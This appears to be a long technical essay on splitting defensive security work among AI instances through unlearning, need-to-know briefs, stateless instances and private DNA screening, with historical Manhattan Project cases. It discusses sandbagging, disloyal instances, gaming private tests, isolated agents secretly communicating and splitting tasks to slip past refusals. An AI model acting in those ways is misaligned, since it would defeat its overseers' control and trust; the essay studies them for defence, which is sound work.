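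When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge from three models, the models' scores on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell by 4 to 6 points. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decrease. That works out to a fall of roughly 20 points in those subjects, compared with 1 to 3 points in the rest. A model with this loss would be a poor choice for biosecurity work that depends on knowing biology.

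Maiwald and colleagues measured the effect of filtering on a task that biologists do. They trained protein models with and without viral proteins in the data, then compared the models' predictions of how mutations would affect a protein with laboratory measurements. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average correlation with the measurements by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for other proteins. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation fell by 0.342. For the influenza family it fell by only 0.018. Filtering can therefore weaken vaccine research on one virus and leave dangerous knowledge of another almost intact. Restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80.

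Filters also discard a good deal of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of the hazardous biology, only 44% of the text it flags is hazardous. Filtering out more subjects may not help much. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology raised the amount of text needed to relearn biology only from 85 to 92 million tokens.

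There is some evidence that a model can help defend against a threat it knows little about. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so a model may be able to recognize a dangerous subject without mastering it. This would be enough for an instance that passes suspicious requests to somebody else. The evidence is weaker for security work. Jin and colleagues' models lost most of their above-chance score on a cybersecurity exam and only 1 to 2 points on MMLU, but neither test involves repairing a program or tracing an intruder. Opus 5 suggests that the ability to find flaws can be separated to some extent from the ability to exploit them, although Anthropic didn't achieve this by removing knowledge.

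### Measuring the unbriefed baseline

Whichever weights the designer uses, they can find out what briefs can protect by questioning the model before giving it one. The closed-book and open-book test is a good pattern for this.

1. Someone who already holds the attack model turns it into questions, with one for each technique, each case fact and each link between steps. One further question asks for the whole route, because a model may know every step and still fail to join them.
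2. A fresh instance answers with no brief and no tools. If the real job includes a search tool, a second instance answers with it.
3. The tester repeats each question in several forms and keeps the highest success rate as *p*₀. Multiple-choice questions need particular care. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio.
4. If the model has been through unlearning, the tester fine-tunes a copy on harmless text and asks again.
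5. The designer records everything the model supplied, and counts only the remainder as knowledge that a brief can protect.

Suppose that the small hospital from the previous section wants no instance to be more than 50% confident of any sensitive answer, and that the test gives these invented results:

| Question | *p*₀ without a brief | Can a brief protect the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider reach the web server? | 0.90 | no |
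| Which machine can write to the file server? | 0.40 | only if the brief contains almost no hints |
| Which account opens the backups? | 0.01 | yes |

The designer gains nothing by leaving the first answer out of a brief, and might as well include it if it helps with the work. The second answer needs more care, because a single careless sentence could push the instance over the limit.

The baseline shows only the minimum that a model knows. A model with the wrong aims could deliberately answer badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 found no instances of this, but the case for compartments rests on the possibility that tests miss such behavior. Small samples also limit what the test can show, as the section on testing explains. A designer should therefore treat a correct answer as proof that the weights supply it, and a wrong one as weaker evidence that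 they don't. Designers also need to repeat the test for every new model, since Opus 5 surpassed its predecessor at cybersecurity without any training aimed at that skill.

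## Writing a brief that tells each instance only what it needs

Once the designer knows which facts a brief can protect, somebody has to decide which instances need each one. This is difficult, and in a test of 33 AI models, the average model got fewer than one case in five entirely right. A brief can also leave out too much, because an instance that doesn't know what its task is for may miss an error or a misuse.

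### From a list of facts to a set of briefs

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the facts that the whole job involves, one to a line.
2. List the roles, with what each has to produce.
3. For each role and each fact, ask whether the role could do its job without the fact. If it could, it doesn't get the fact.
4. Write each brief from the facts assigned to that role.
5. Check each brief for omissions (facts the role needs but didn't get) and leaks (facts it got but doesn't need).

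Suppose the small hospital wants to repair weakness 1, which lets outsiders into its web server through an old file-upload page, and to update its antivirus software in the same week. It uses three instances: one to repair the page, one to test the repair and one to update the antivirus software.

| Fact | Repairer | Tester | Antivirus updater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The upload page on the web server has a flaw | yes | yes | no |
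| The tester's list of checks | no | yes | no |
| The antivirus version on each machine | no | no | yes |
| The hospital allows changes only on Sunday night | yes | no | yes |
| The web server can write to the file server | no | no | no |
| Whom to tell about a problem | yes | yes | yes |

The repairer doesn't get the list of checks, because it could then satisfy the checks without closing the hole. Nobody gets the fact about the file server, although it is part of why the repair is urgent.

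The table shows only what each role needs to know. A role may need two facts that the designer has decided to keep apart, so the last step should also check each column against the list of forbidden combinations. A simple program can do this before anyone starts writing the briefs. If a role needs a forbidden combination, the designer has to divide the role further or give it to someone more trusted.

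Whoever fills in the table sees every fact in it, so an AI that does this job must be more trustworthy than the other instances need to be.

### How well AI models assign facts

Many AI systems already have one instance that plans a job and writes briefs for the others. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models write those briefs. It uses 110 scenarios, each with 2 to 6 roles and 7 to 13 facts in shuffled order. Ten of the scenarios concern intelligence, security operations and the search for software vulnerabilities. Every scenario also contains a distractor, such as a tip on laying out a prompt. The tip may help the model that writes the briefs, but it is useless to the instances that receive them.

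In one scenario, five instances work on a mathematical problem. A theorist and a coder each have a reviewer, and a dispatcher decides whose turn it is. The dispatcher needs only one of the scenario's twelve facts, the rule for taking turns. The theorist needs five, including the background to the problem, but should not see the instructions for reviewing the theory.

Each model did two tasks for every scenario. In the assignment task, it listed the facts each role should get, and in the writing task, it wrote the briefs. Sun and colleagues ran both tasks twice, with the facts in different orders, which gave 14,520 results for 33 commercial models. A result passes only if every role has all the facts it needs and no others. The average pass rate was 17.2%. GPT-5.5 was far ahead of the rest at 62.0%, with 55.5% in the assignment task and 68.6% in the writing task.

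The reported average leakage of 217.9% is the number of leaks per scenario written as a percentage, so it can exceed 100%. Each unneeded fact in each role's brief counts as one leak. In the assignment task, the average model made about 2.2 leaks per scenario, and GPT-5.5 made about one leak in every two scenarios.

For compartments, it matters a great deal which facts leak. A stray tip about prompt layout does no harm, whereas another role's facts may complete an attack route. Subtracting the leaked distractors from the total separates the two:

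| Model | Strict pass rate, both tasks | Leaks per 100 scenarios, assignment task | Distractors | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0% | 88.2 | 42.3 | 45.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 31.4% | 39.5 | 38.2 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8% | 24.5 | 24.1 | 0.4 |
| Average of 33 models | 17.2% | 217.9 | 71.6 | 146.3 |

Claude Fable 5 passed half as many scenarios as GPT-5.5, but it almost never gave a role facts that belonged to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked even less, partly because it left out more than a third of the facts that roles needed, while Fable 5 left out about 4%. A designer who cares mainly about separation might therefore prefer a model from the middle of the ranking. In the writing task, 99% of the facts GPT-5.5 included belonged in the brief, compared with 96% in the assignment task.

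Newer models did not reliably score higher. The three versions of GPT-5.6 scored between 16.6% and 42.7%, all below GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.9%, below Opus 4.7's 19.1%. Programming skill doesn't seem to carry over either, since Opus 4.8 is a strong coding model.

### Where the briefs went wrong

Sun and colleagues describe five kinds of failure. Leaked distractors are the least serious. When a model leaks one role's facts to another, those facts may change how the second role behaves. For example, a coder that sees the private tests can write a program that passes them without solving the problem.

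Models also confused which role owned which file. When one pair of instances writes a plan and another pair writes the solution, the models often sent the instructions for one file to the wrong pair. Two such instructions had leak rates of 23.7% and 26.6%. In a compartmented system, an instance with the wrong file instructions might write its findings where another compartment can read them.

The opposite mistake was leaving out background that several roles needed. Depending on the type of scenario, models omitted it for 12% to 39% of the roles that produced something and for 17% to 45% of the reviewers. Such a brief looks good because it is short, and someone checking only for leaks would miss the omission.

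The fifth failure is writing a brief without considering what its reader can see. Some models put the instruction to read a file inside that file. Others forbade actions that the instance would never have thought of. The second mistake can easily leak a case fact. For example, a brief that warns the repairer not to touch the connection to the file server reveals that the connection exists. Limiting the instance's permissions would prevent the action without mentioning it.

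More roles generally made the task harder. That is a problem for compartments, because dividing a route more finely requires more briefs, which creates more chances to leak part of it. In a test of six models, adding up to three irrelevant distractors also raised the average to 1.2 leaks per scenario, so pruning the list of facts before assigning them probably helps.

The usual remedies did little. Sun and colleagues asked three small models to list which facts each role needed, and why, before writing the briefs. None passed more scenarios, and two leaked more distractors. These models failed nearly every scenario anyway, so the result is weak evidence about stronger ones. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. On a subset of 30 scenarios, GPT-5.5 passed 63.3% at medium effort and 53.3% at both low and high effort.

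It is safer to have the model only assign facts to instances, a person correct the table, and an ordinary program paste the approved facts into each brief, so that the writing step can't add a leak. If a model writes the briefs, checking them by program is harder than it looks. Sun and colleagues' checker, which compares distinctive words and short phrases, agreed with human judges on 712 of 716 samples, but they note that it can miss a required fact if the model has reworded it well. Presumably it can also miss a reworded leak.

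Their answer key also depends on judgment, because the five of them decided together what each role needs and have not measured whether outsiders would agree. They also did not run the instances to see whether bad briefs led to bad work. The best-known cases showing what happens when workers get too little information come from the Manhattan Project.

### The uranium plant at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project separated uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium, from the ordinary kind at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that the Army deliberately kept the plant's staff ignorant. Senior people knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the workers below them did not know what they were doing at all.

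The plant's staff kept getting a measurement wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting them, against Army policy. He noticed workers wheeling around a tank of uranium dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They saw no reason not to. The Army had worked out how much uranium a bomb needs and knew that the plant would never hold that much in one place. It did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that carry a chain reaction from atom to atom, and that slow neutrons do this far more effectively. By Feynman's account, a hundredth of the amount could be enough in water to start a reaction that would kill people nearby.

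Los Alamos sent Feynman to inspect the plant. The danger was worse than Segrè had reported, because he had seen the boxes of uranium stacked in one room but not those on the other side of the wall. Before Feynman met the staff to explain the remedy, a lieutenant passed on the colonel's order to tell them only what to do, and not how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people could not obey safety rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless the staff were told how neutrons work. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

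This story comes from one participant, who told it years later and enjoyed telling stories. In *Feynman's War*, the historian Peter Galison uses wartime records to date the meeting to 25 April 1944 and to identify the colonel and the lieutenant who attended. He also shows that Feynman gave the staff plenty of rules. Feynman's report went through the plant building by building, with weights, batch sizes and quantities of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. For uranium enriched to 50%, the limit in water without cadmium was 350 grams. Over the following months, Feynman also gave engineers approximate methods of calculation for new tanks and storage rooms. In November an officer used his own estimates to propose a cadmium coating for some tanks, and Feynman showed that the coating was unnecessary. The officer's mistake was on the side of safety, and he could not have made the proposal from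 a list of rules.

### The computing group at Los Alamos

Feynman's second story is about young soldiers who ran calculations for the bomb on punched-card machines. They had engineering ability, but nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they had finished three problems in nine months. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got special permission for Feynman to explain the purpose to them. The group then did nine problems in three months, nine times their earlier rate. They worked at night without supervision and invented several of the programs. When they found an error in a deck of 50 cards, they worked out that it affected only nearby cards at first, so they could recalculate about ten cards and catch up with the rest.

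Feynman credits the whole improvement to telling them the purpose, but other things changed around the same time. He had replaced a supervisor who, by his account, had become too absorbed in the machines to supervise anybody. The group also learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once. The lecture alone therefore probably had less than a ninefold effect. Knowing the purpose still plausibly helped them catch mistakes, since someone who knows that a higher pressure means a larger explosion has some idea which results to expect.

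### The case for keeping the compartments

General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, argued in his memoir that compartments helped efficiency as well as secrecy, because they kept people to their own jobs. The historian Stanley Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, writes that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many critical components. The best-known complaints about the compartments, such as Feynman's and Szilard's, come from scientists. Steven Shapin, another historian, notes that thousands of lower-level workers knew nothing about the intended product, and the plants still delivered it. Feynman's memoir also illustrates the danger of openness. He once borrowed a car from Klaus Fuchs, a friend in his dormitory, who turned out to be using it to carry secrets away from Los Alamos.

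Los Alamos settled on a compromise. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, Alex Wellerstein reproduces a memo in which Oppenheimer looked for a middle way between the free exchange most of the scientists wanted and Groves's compartments. According to the Nuclear Museum, senior scientists wore white badges that admitted them to Oppenheimer's lectures on the whole project's progress, while people with red or blue badges heard only what their work required.

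After the war, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, moved further toward openness. The blog Sigint Historian (2022) describes how the agency replaced most of the internal compartments of its wartime predecessor at Bletchley Park with a system that started from vetting staff. GCHQ could use fewer compartments because it had better grounds to trust its people. A designer who divides work among AIs is adding compartments, and should expect to lose some of the openness GCHQ gained.

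### What an instance loses with the purpose

Unlike the staff at Oak Ridge, who lacked the general knowledge, a large language model has already learned neutron physics in training. A lean brief leaves out the connection between that knowledge and the task. An instance that can explain phishing in detail may still open a phishing attachment if its instructions give it no reason to check why the attachment is there.

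*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a case of this kind, in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet was operating a computer for an honest user. Given the user's whole request, the model recognized an email as phishing and refused to download or run the attached script. When the researchers split the same request into subtasks, it no longer did so. They also found that when Claude 4.5 models refused a task, they nearly always refused at the first step and rarely reconsidered later. There may therefore be only one good opportunity for a brief to prompt the right suspicion.

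Dividing a job can also hide a malicious user's intent from each agent involved. But Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* that some recent models resist this in some domains. GPT-5.4, for example, completed none of the harmful code-generation tasks under any division of roles.

So a brief without the purpose protects against a disloyal instance and handicaps a loyal one. Let *p* again be the probability that the instance is disloyal, and let *D* be the harm prevented in that case by hiding the purpose. Let *q* be the probability that the task contains an error or misuse that a loyal instance would catch only if it knew the purpose, and *L* the resulting loss. Hiding the purpose is worthwhile when

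*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *L*

If *p* is 1% and *q* is 2%, *D* has to be about twice *L*. The more an operator trusts the instance, the stronger the case for telling it the purpose. For an instance that only updates antivirus programs, *D* is small, because learning why the updates matter gives it little new power. *D* is much larger for an instance that would learn the complete route to the backups.

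### Rules, reasons and general reasons

A designer can often avoid choosing between the whole purpose and none of it. The repairer at the small hospital could get any of three briefs:

| Brief | Wording | A mistake the instance could notice | What it learns about the routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Switch off the upload page and change nothing else. | The page is still on. | The upload page matters. |
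| Full reasons | Switch off the upload page, because an outsider could use it to reach the file server or an administrator's workstation, and then the backups. | A second page gives the same access, or the way to the file server is still open. | Both complete routes |
| General reasons | Switch off the upload page. Outsiders use such pages to run their own programs on a server, and the aim is to stop them doing so on this one. | A second page gives the same access. | An outsider could take over the web server. |

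The general version reveals little. In the invented baseline test, the model already assigned a probability of 0.90 to outsiders reaching the web server, and it knows from training what attackers do with such pages. Reminding it of this adds almost no leakage by Glukhov and colleagues' measure and makes it much more likely to notice a second faulty page. Feynman did roughly the same at Oak Ridge when he explained how neutrons behave in water, which the staff needed to know for safety, while they did not need the design of the bomb.

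The method has limits. If the designer has filtered a subject out of the weights, general reasons reintroduce some of it, so the brief for a DNA-screening instance with no knowledge of virology should not include an introduction to it. General reasons also don't help with some tasks. An instance choosing which of five repairs to make first needs details of how this hospital's machines connect, and general remarks about attackers don't provide them. General reasons may not bring the same inventiveness either, because the computing group improved after hearing the purpose of their own calculations.

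An instance also has no way to check the purpose stated in its brief, and a malicious user can supply a respectable but false one. The purpose should therefore come from the designer's approved list of facts, and the instance should treat any other explanation in a document or message as unconfirmed.

Even a well-written brief won't reveal a danger that comes from two compartments together. At Oak Ridge, a full explanation of neutrons would not have told the people in one room about the boxes behind the wall. Somebody had to walk through the whole plant, or the people in both rooms had to report to the same place what they were storing. Groups that hold scattered facts often fail to pool them, as the section on investigating intrusions discusses, so each brief should name a place to report anything that doesn't fit. Groves later recalled a similar arrangement, in which anyone who thought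 something would delay the project by even a day was to telephone him directly.

Reports of this kind lead to questions, and each answer adds to the brief. If the repairer asks whether it may leave a second page running because the file server seems to depend on it, a helpful reply could reveal the step that was withheld from everyone. Before sending a reply, whoever writes it should add it to the instance's column in the table and check again for forbidden combinations.

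## Making instances forget and keeping them apart

Everything the repairer reads stays in its context until the task ends, including replies to its questions and any facts it comes across. Starting each task with an empty context keeps this knowledge from building up. This is easy in principle, because a model's weights don't change while it works. Nothing carries over from an earlier task unless software feeds the old text back in. In practice, the software around the model tends to keep much of that text.

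### One task from start to finish

Suppose the small hospital asks a stateless instance to close weakness 1, the old upload page on its web server.

1. The operator starts a copy of the model on an empty temporary machine, and loads the brief, the page's source code and a list of permitted tools.
2. The instance reads the code and runs its tools. Every result goes into its context. One configuration file mentions the file server, so the instance learns a fact that the designer had left out of every brief.
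3. The instance produces a corrected page and a short report.
4. The operator copies out the page and the report, then erases the context and the temporary machine.

The next instance starts without the information the previous one handled. This can avoid cardinal aggregation, the danger that comes from having many items of one kind. For example, if a new stateless instance handles each outage report from a communications network, no instance receives the full list of failed circuits.

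Statelessness also makes the Chinese Wall less restrictive. An analyst who has read one oil company's files can't work on its competitor, because nobody can make the analyst forget them. A model can work in one compartment today and a conflicting one tomorrow, if the fourth step erases everything.

### What survives the task

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI assistant, leaves on a computer's disk by comparing copies of the disk made before and after each action. The richest records were the session transcripts, which contain the conversation, every tool call and every result. If the assistant read a file, investigators could often recover the file's old contents from the transcript. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from an index. The assistant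 also has standing instructions to start each new session by reading its notes from the two most recent days. Closing one session and opening another therefore doesn't produce a stateless instance.

At the hospital, several kinds of record could give a later instance what the designer meant to scatter:

| Record | What a later instance could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Working files | A comment in the code that explains why the upload page was dangerous |
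| Transcripts and logs | Every document and tool result that earlier instances saw |
| Saved memory | Conclusions that an earlier instance drew from several tasks |
| Search index | Passages from documents in other compartments |
| Results stored by a tool | The network scanner's last list of machines |
| Ticket history | Which machines have flaws, and which repairs somebody postponed |

The ticket history may be the most dangerous of these, because an instance has a good reason to read it (to avoid repeating work) and the postponed repairs in it amount to a list of open weaknesses.

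Some systems also save a model's intermediate calculations to avoid processing the same text twice. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which reusing saved calculations led to different decisions than recomputing them from the same visible text. The saved calculations carried information from the context in which they were made. Operators should therefore not share them between compartments.

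Deleting a record is not enough to make an agent forget it if something else was made from that record. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, had software copy the agent's records into a summary, and then deleted the original message. The summary still contained the code, and a single question recovered it about two thirds of the time, but never from a matched agent that had not received it. In a second test, they stored only the code's three parts, in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three small, fairly old models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases. Deleting or rebuilding every summary made from the original message reduced recovery to zero, but this required a complete record of which summaries came from which messages.

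In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to an attack route, inferring a secret from the messages around it. They wrote 456 secrets into long fictional conversations and surrounded each with about eight messages that hinted at it without stating it. In one example, a user asks an assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife, but other messages still mention the contract, the firm's owner and the marriage. The model that checked the design never inferred a secret from the best single hint, but it did so 96% to 99% of the time when given all the hints together.

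After the researchers deleted the message that stated the secret, a model that received all the surviving hints could still recover it in 85% to 99% of cases. They then let an AI choose ten more messages to delete from a list of twenty candidates, which lowered the recovery rate to between 39% and 76%. On average, deleting the right three messages would have been enough. The cleanup failed mainly because the search for candidates selected messages that resembled the deletion request, which found only about half of the hints. Following names from one message to the next might have worked better. At the hospital, this would mean searching for every record that mentions the web server, whatever its subject.

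A quick check can make such a cleanup look far more successful than it was. In one of the memory systems, asking the assistant ordinary questions after cleanup recovered only 8% to 11% of the secrets, but giving the same model the surviving hints recovered 41% to 46%.

It is therefore safer to keep records out of the instances' reach from the start than to clean them up later. The operator should not delete them all, because it needs logs to enforce the rules on what each instance may see and to investigate a disloyal one. It can send the logs to a store that instances can write to but not read. That store holds information from every compartment, so anyone who can read it can combine what the compartments kept separate.

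### Separating instances that run at the same time

Instances can also pass facts to each other while they work, through a shared folder, a ticket system or a code repository. The basic precautions are to give each instance its own temporary machine and account, and to block network connections between the machines. A program should collect the results and accept only fixed fields, such as a machine name and a status of "repaired" or "not repaired". Limiting only the length of the results is much weaker, because "internet > web server > file server > backups" describes a complete attack route in fewer than 50 characters.

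METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with each other.

### Forgetting is different from not knowing

An instance that sees steps 2 and 4 of an attack route against the hospital will probably guess step 1. Erasing its context removes the guess, but a new copy with the same weights and the same brief is likely to make it again.

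Some evidence of this comes from real investigations. *SherAgent* (2026) describes an AI system that a security operations center uses to trace break-ins to their source. In three independent runs on the same cases, it gave identical results 88.5% of the time. A simpler AI system with much less guidance on how to search did so 66.5% of the time. SherAgent's runs sometimes agreed because they shared a mistake or failure, but most of its answers were correct, so separate runs usually reached the same correct conclusion.

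Using many short-lived instances also gives the model many chances to guess. In the invented baseline test, an unbriefed instance had a 40% chance of naming the machine that can write to the file server. If ten copies guessed independently, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. Copies of one model tend to guess alike, so the real chance would be between 40% and 99.4%.

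Forgetting still limits what an instance can do with a correct guess. The instance has to use the guess before the task ends, and can't combine it later with something from another compartment. But if the guess itself is dangerous, erasing the context afterwards is too late, so the designer has to change the brief or the weights.

### Ought's relay experiments

Before language models could do this kind of work, the research organization Ought studied whether people could solve hard problems in small, self-contained pieces. From September to November 2018, it ran a relay in which each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to the next. Ought also added a chat for discussing strategies. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, and would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes.

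About a hundred people signed up. Ought (2018) counted 281 attempts on 40 problems, which took about 47 hours in total and produced four solutions. At the solo rate, one capable player could have solved all 40 in 13 to 60 hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair because 15 of the problems had fewer than five attempts, and some players could not have solved the problems under any conditions.

The notes caused much of the trouble. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. That player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a job that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, one faulty line of code was still there when the last of 41 players began, because nobody could learn enough of the program in ten minutes to find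 it.

In Ought's *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans write that the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for inexperienced players on these problems. They had not compared the two rigorously, and they thought players might improve as they learned to divide up the work. Writing tests for each part seemed to help, as did spending some of the ten minutes preparing the next player's work.

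The relay tested forgetting but not need-to-know access, since every player could see the original problem and all the notes. In a parallel series, Ought came closer to compartments by splitting reading-comprehension questions into trees of smaller questions, with each person seeing only one piece at a time. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Ought found this neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and expected that its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice.

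An AI instance can read ten pages in seconds, so it would avoid much of the delay that the relay players faced. But if the notes are good and each hospital instance reads everything its predecessors wrote, the last one would know roughly what a single long-running instance would have known.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI instances can complete a very long job while forgetting everything between steps. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

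Each agent made one move. Its prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent returned the next move and the resulting position, and software then put that position into a new agent's prompt. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model.

A model that makes one mistake in every thousand moves would make about a thousand in the whole puzzle, so several agents voted on each move. Voting continued until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Let *e* be the chance that a single answer is wrong, and *k* the required lead. If there is only one competing wrong answer and errors are independent, the vote goes wrong with probability

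*e*ᵏ / (*e*ᵏ + (1 − *e*)ᵏ)

With *e* = 0.001 and *k* = 3, the chance of an error is about one in a billion per move, or one in a thousand for the entire puzzle. The system also discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. It completed all the moves without an error, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that this kind of division could make AI safer. An agent with one narrow job is easier to contain and audit because an operator can strictly limit what it sees and affects. Running several agents independently on each step should make it harder for them to collude, and small models can do most of the work. The experiment did not test any of these safety claims.

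Each agent had a narrow job, but its prompt contained the full strategy and the position of every disk, which is enough to work out all the remaining moves. At the hospital, this would be like giving every instance both complete attack routes and asking each to make one repair. MAKER therefore provides good evidence for statelessness but little for compartments.

Voting also depends on the agents making different mistakes. In two runs over 10,000 sampled moves, no move was wrong in both. But copies that shared a harmful aim might all vote for the same harmful action.

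Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to devise one. Their Towers of Hanoi experiment tested only the first, because they had a reliable strategy before the first move. In preliminary experiments, they also had agents work out for themselves how to divide up the multiplication of large numbers, with promising results. They still ask whether some important problems can't be divided this way, or would take too much computation to divide. Some defensive work, such as installing a known update on a thousand machines, is much like the Towers of Hanoi task. But an investigator facing a new attack doesn't know in advance how many steps it has or which records matter, and has to work out how to divide the problem while solving it.

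### What forgetting costs a long investigation

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryArena*, built 701 tasks in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. In one, an agent buys a television and must later choose a stand that fits it. In others, it works through a chain of results from a mathematics or physics paper. Chen and Paracha (2026), in *Leto*, used these tasks to compare agents with no memory of earlier sessions, agents that saw the full history, and agents that received passages from the history resembling the current request. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each completed:

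| Task | No memory | Full history | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Group travel | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Web search | 8.1 | 3.2 | 13.6 |
| Mathematics | 15.0 | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| Physics | 30.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| Average | 10.6 | 14.8 | 16.2 |

Chen and Paracha's memory system, Leto, averaged 18.3%, and its advantage over having no memory grew as the chain got longer. The full-history agent ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, so current models would probably score higher throughout. The physics result, a rise from 6 solved problems to 10, comes from only 20 problems. In addition, He and colleagues designed the tasks so that later sessions make little sense without the earlier ones. The results therefore show how much forgetting hurts performance when steps depend heavily on each other, as in tracing an intruder. Forgetting would have almost no effect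 on a task like updating antivirus software one machine at a time.

In web search, the full history reduced the number of solved tasks from 18 to 7 out of 221, so a designer can withhold much of the history without necessarily harming the work. But the most useful part to keep may also be the most sensitive. For long tasks, Leto starts each session with the current facts grouped by the thing they describe, followed by summaries of earlier sessions. In a hospital investigation, this would produce an entry for each machine listing its connections and weaknesses, which is close to a map of the attack routes.

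*SherAgent* deals with lost memory by keeping a tree of the events found so far. The tree records which program created which file, and when, and marks each branch as new, in progress or finished. The model sees the tree whenever it chooses what to examine next. Over three runs, SherAgent found the attacker's entry point in an average of 92.2% of 175 cases, compared with 61.1% for the plainer AI system. SherAgent also had better search instructions, so the tree explains only part of the difference.

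By the end of a successful investigation, the tree traces the attack back to its starting point and gives any instance that reads it much of the attack model. The operator can at least limit this memory to one case by erasing the instances' copy of the tree when the case closes. This keeps the tree available during the investigation, but if the same intruder returns six weeks later, the instances will have to start from nothing.

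## Screening against a threat list that stays secret

Checking an item against a list of known dangers requires no memory of earlier items. Tracing an intruder does require memory, because each step depends on the last. The checker only has to return a yes or a no, and with suitable cryptography it doesn't need to be able to read the list. Of the defensive jobs considered here, this one is the easiest to compartmentalize, and a system for screening DNA orders already works this way.

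### Turning a biological question into a lookup

Some companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and a customer could order part of a dangerous virus. Members of an industry consortium, who handle an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, voluntarily screen their orders. The usual method checks each order for similarities to known pathogens, but it flags many harmless genes, so human experts have to review the results. MIT Media Lab's *Secure DNA* notes that these experts see the customer's order, which may be a trade secret. It also notes that the list of hazards is necessarily public, so nobody can add a newly discovered threat without publicly revealing it.

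*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that tries to close both leaks. SecureDNA first checks whether any part of a sequence appears on the list, instead of judging whether the sequence is dangerous. To build the list, a curator cuts each known hazard into short stretches called windows, some only 30 DNA letters long, adds altered versions that would probably still function, and removes any window that also occurs in harmless genes.

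The lookup's effectiveness depends on predicting those altered versions. Secure DNA's *Manuscripts* page summarizes an experiment in which researchers protected nine windows of M13, a virus that infects bacteria, and made about 21,000 attempts to get past each one. The windows that could reliably block these attempts had features in common, and the researchers then looked for those features in regulated pathogens.

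### How SecureDNA checks an order

The system has to compare the order's windows with the hazard windows without showing either list to the other side. SecureDNA disguises both lists with a hash, a calculation that is easy to perform and very hard to reverse, and adds a secret key to the calculation. A third party, the key server, holds the key and applies it without seeing the windows. If the hash used no key, or a key that both sides knew, either side could hash millions of guesses and look for matches, because the windows are short and many genomes are public.

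1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into overlapping windows and turns each window *x* into a number, *M*(*x*).
2. It picks a random number *β* and computes *M*(*x*)^*β*. This is called blinding, because the result looks random to anyone who doesn't know *β*.
3. The key server raises the blinded number to the power of its secret key *k* and sends it back.
4. The company's software cancels *β*, which leaves *M*(*x*)^*k*.
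5. The software sends this to a database server, which holds the hazard windows disguised with the same key. The server reports whether there is a match.
6. If there is, the company refuses the order, unless the customer has permission to work with that hazard.

A small example shows why the blinding cancels, using remainders after division by 23, where *M*(*x*) = 3, *β* = 5 and *k* = 4. The software computes 3⁵ = 243 and sends the remainder, 13. The key server computes 13⁴ and returns the remainder, 18. In this arithmetic the powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps, and 5 × 9 = 45 is one more than a multiple of 11, so raising to the ninth power undoes raising to the fifth. The software computes 18⁹, which leaves 12, the same remainder as 3⁴ = 81. The key server handled only 13 and 18. The real system uses numbers far too large for anyone to work backward.

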